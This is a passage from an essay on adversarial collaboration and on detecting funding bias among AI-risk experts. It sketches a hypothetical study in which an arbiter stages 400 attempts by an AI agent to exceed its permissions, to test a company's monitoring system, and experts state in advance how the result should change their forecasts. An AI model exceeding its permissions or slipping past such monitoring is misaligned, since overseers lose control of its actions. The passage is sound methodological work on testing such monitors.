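An adversarial collaboration can expose one-sided reasoning whether it comes from money, friendship or pride, but it cannot expose a bias that both sides share. Suppose each expert's estimate is the true risk plus a shared bias *s* and a personal bias *b*:

first estimate − second estimate = (truth + *s* + *b*₁) − (truth + *s* + *b*₂) = *b*₁ − *b*₂

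A bias that both experts share cancels out when their estimates are compared, so the size of their disagreement contains no information about it. If the true risk is 5% and a common funder has led both experts to add 10 points, they could settle a dispute between 14% and 16% by agreeing on 15% and still be 10 points too high. Similarly, two company employees could agree on a figure that was too low.

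The method also needs a test that gives a result soon enough to matter. Killingsworth and Kahneman could check their guess in existing data, while Blake and Yael have to wait until 2030 for a result that probably won't resolve most of their disagreement. FRI's study is still useful for detecting bias, because the participants recorded how much each answer should change their forecasts. In 2030, researchers could ask for their forecasts again and see who had changed them as much as they said they would.

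### Pairing experts with opposed financial interests

A study designed to detect funding bias would choose people for their financial interests as well as their opinions. Suppose Lena works for an AI company and owns shares in it, and Omar works for a nonprofit whose donors fund research on losing control of AI. They disagree about whether the company's monitoring system can catch an AI agent that exceeds its permissions. Lena's shares could lose value if the system fails, and Omar's nonprofit could have more trouble raising money if the system works. The organisers would need to check that their interests are opposed, because some donors to AI safety also own shares in AI companies.

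An arbiter with no stake in the result would run the study and be paid from a pooled fund or a levy. The company would have to agree in advance to keep the system unchanged during the test, to let the arbiter publish any result, and not to punish Lena for admitting she was wrong. A former employee who still owned shares would have much the same financial interest as Lena and less to fear from the company.

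The arbiter could stage 400 attempts by an agent to exceed its permissions. Lena and Omar might agree that a catch rate of at least 90% would support her view, 80% or less would support his, and anything in between would support neither. If the true rate were about 90%, chance would rarely shift the measured rate by more than three percentage points, so the test could clearly distinguish their predictions.

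Before the test, both would also forecast something that nobody could know immediately, such as whether one of the company's agents will cause a serious incident within two years. Suppose Omar says 40% and Lena says 5%. Each then states how much the test should change that forecast:

- Omar says that a catch rate of at least 90% is three times as likely if no incident is coming. This result should therefore divide his odds by 3, which lowers his forecast from 40% to 18%.
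- Lena says that a catch rate of 80% or less is four times as likely if an incident is coming. This result should multiply her odds by 4, which raises her forecast from 5% to 17%.

If the system catches 94% of the attempts and Omar lowers his forecast only to 35%, he has moved much less than his own reasoning requires. The same is true of Lena if the system catches 75% and she raises hers only to 6%. Either might have found a real flaw in the test, so the joint article should let them explain. Each could also propose one further experiment, as in Kahneman's rules.

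One pair could not show that money made an expert change their forecast too little, because some people are just stubborn. The organisers would need many pairs, and a comparison group of people who started with similar forecasts but had no money at stake. Funding bias would be the likelier explanation if the experts with conflicts changed their forecasts too little mainly when the result was bad for their employer or donors, and the comparison group did not show the same pattern. It still wouldn't be certain, because the people most stubborn about a view may also be the most likely to take a job that depends on it.

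AI experts without financial ties are scarce, so the comparison group would be hard to recruit. Organisers could fill part of it with specialists from neighbouring fields, such as computer security, who can judge a monitoring test without having worked on AI risk. They could also start with claims about tests that finish within weeks, so that each expert could take part several times and the study would need fewer people.
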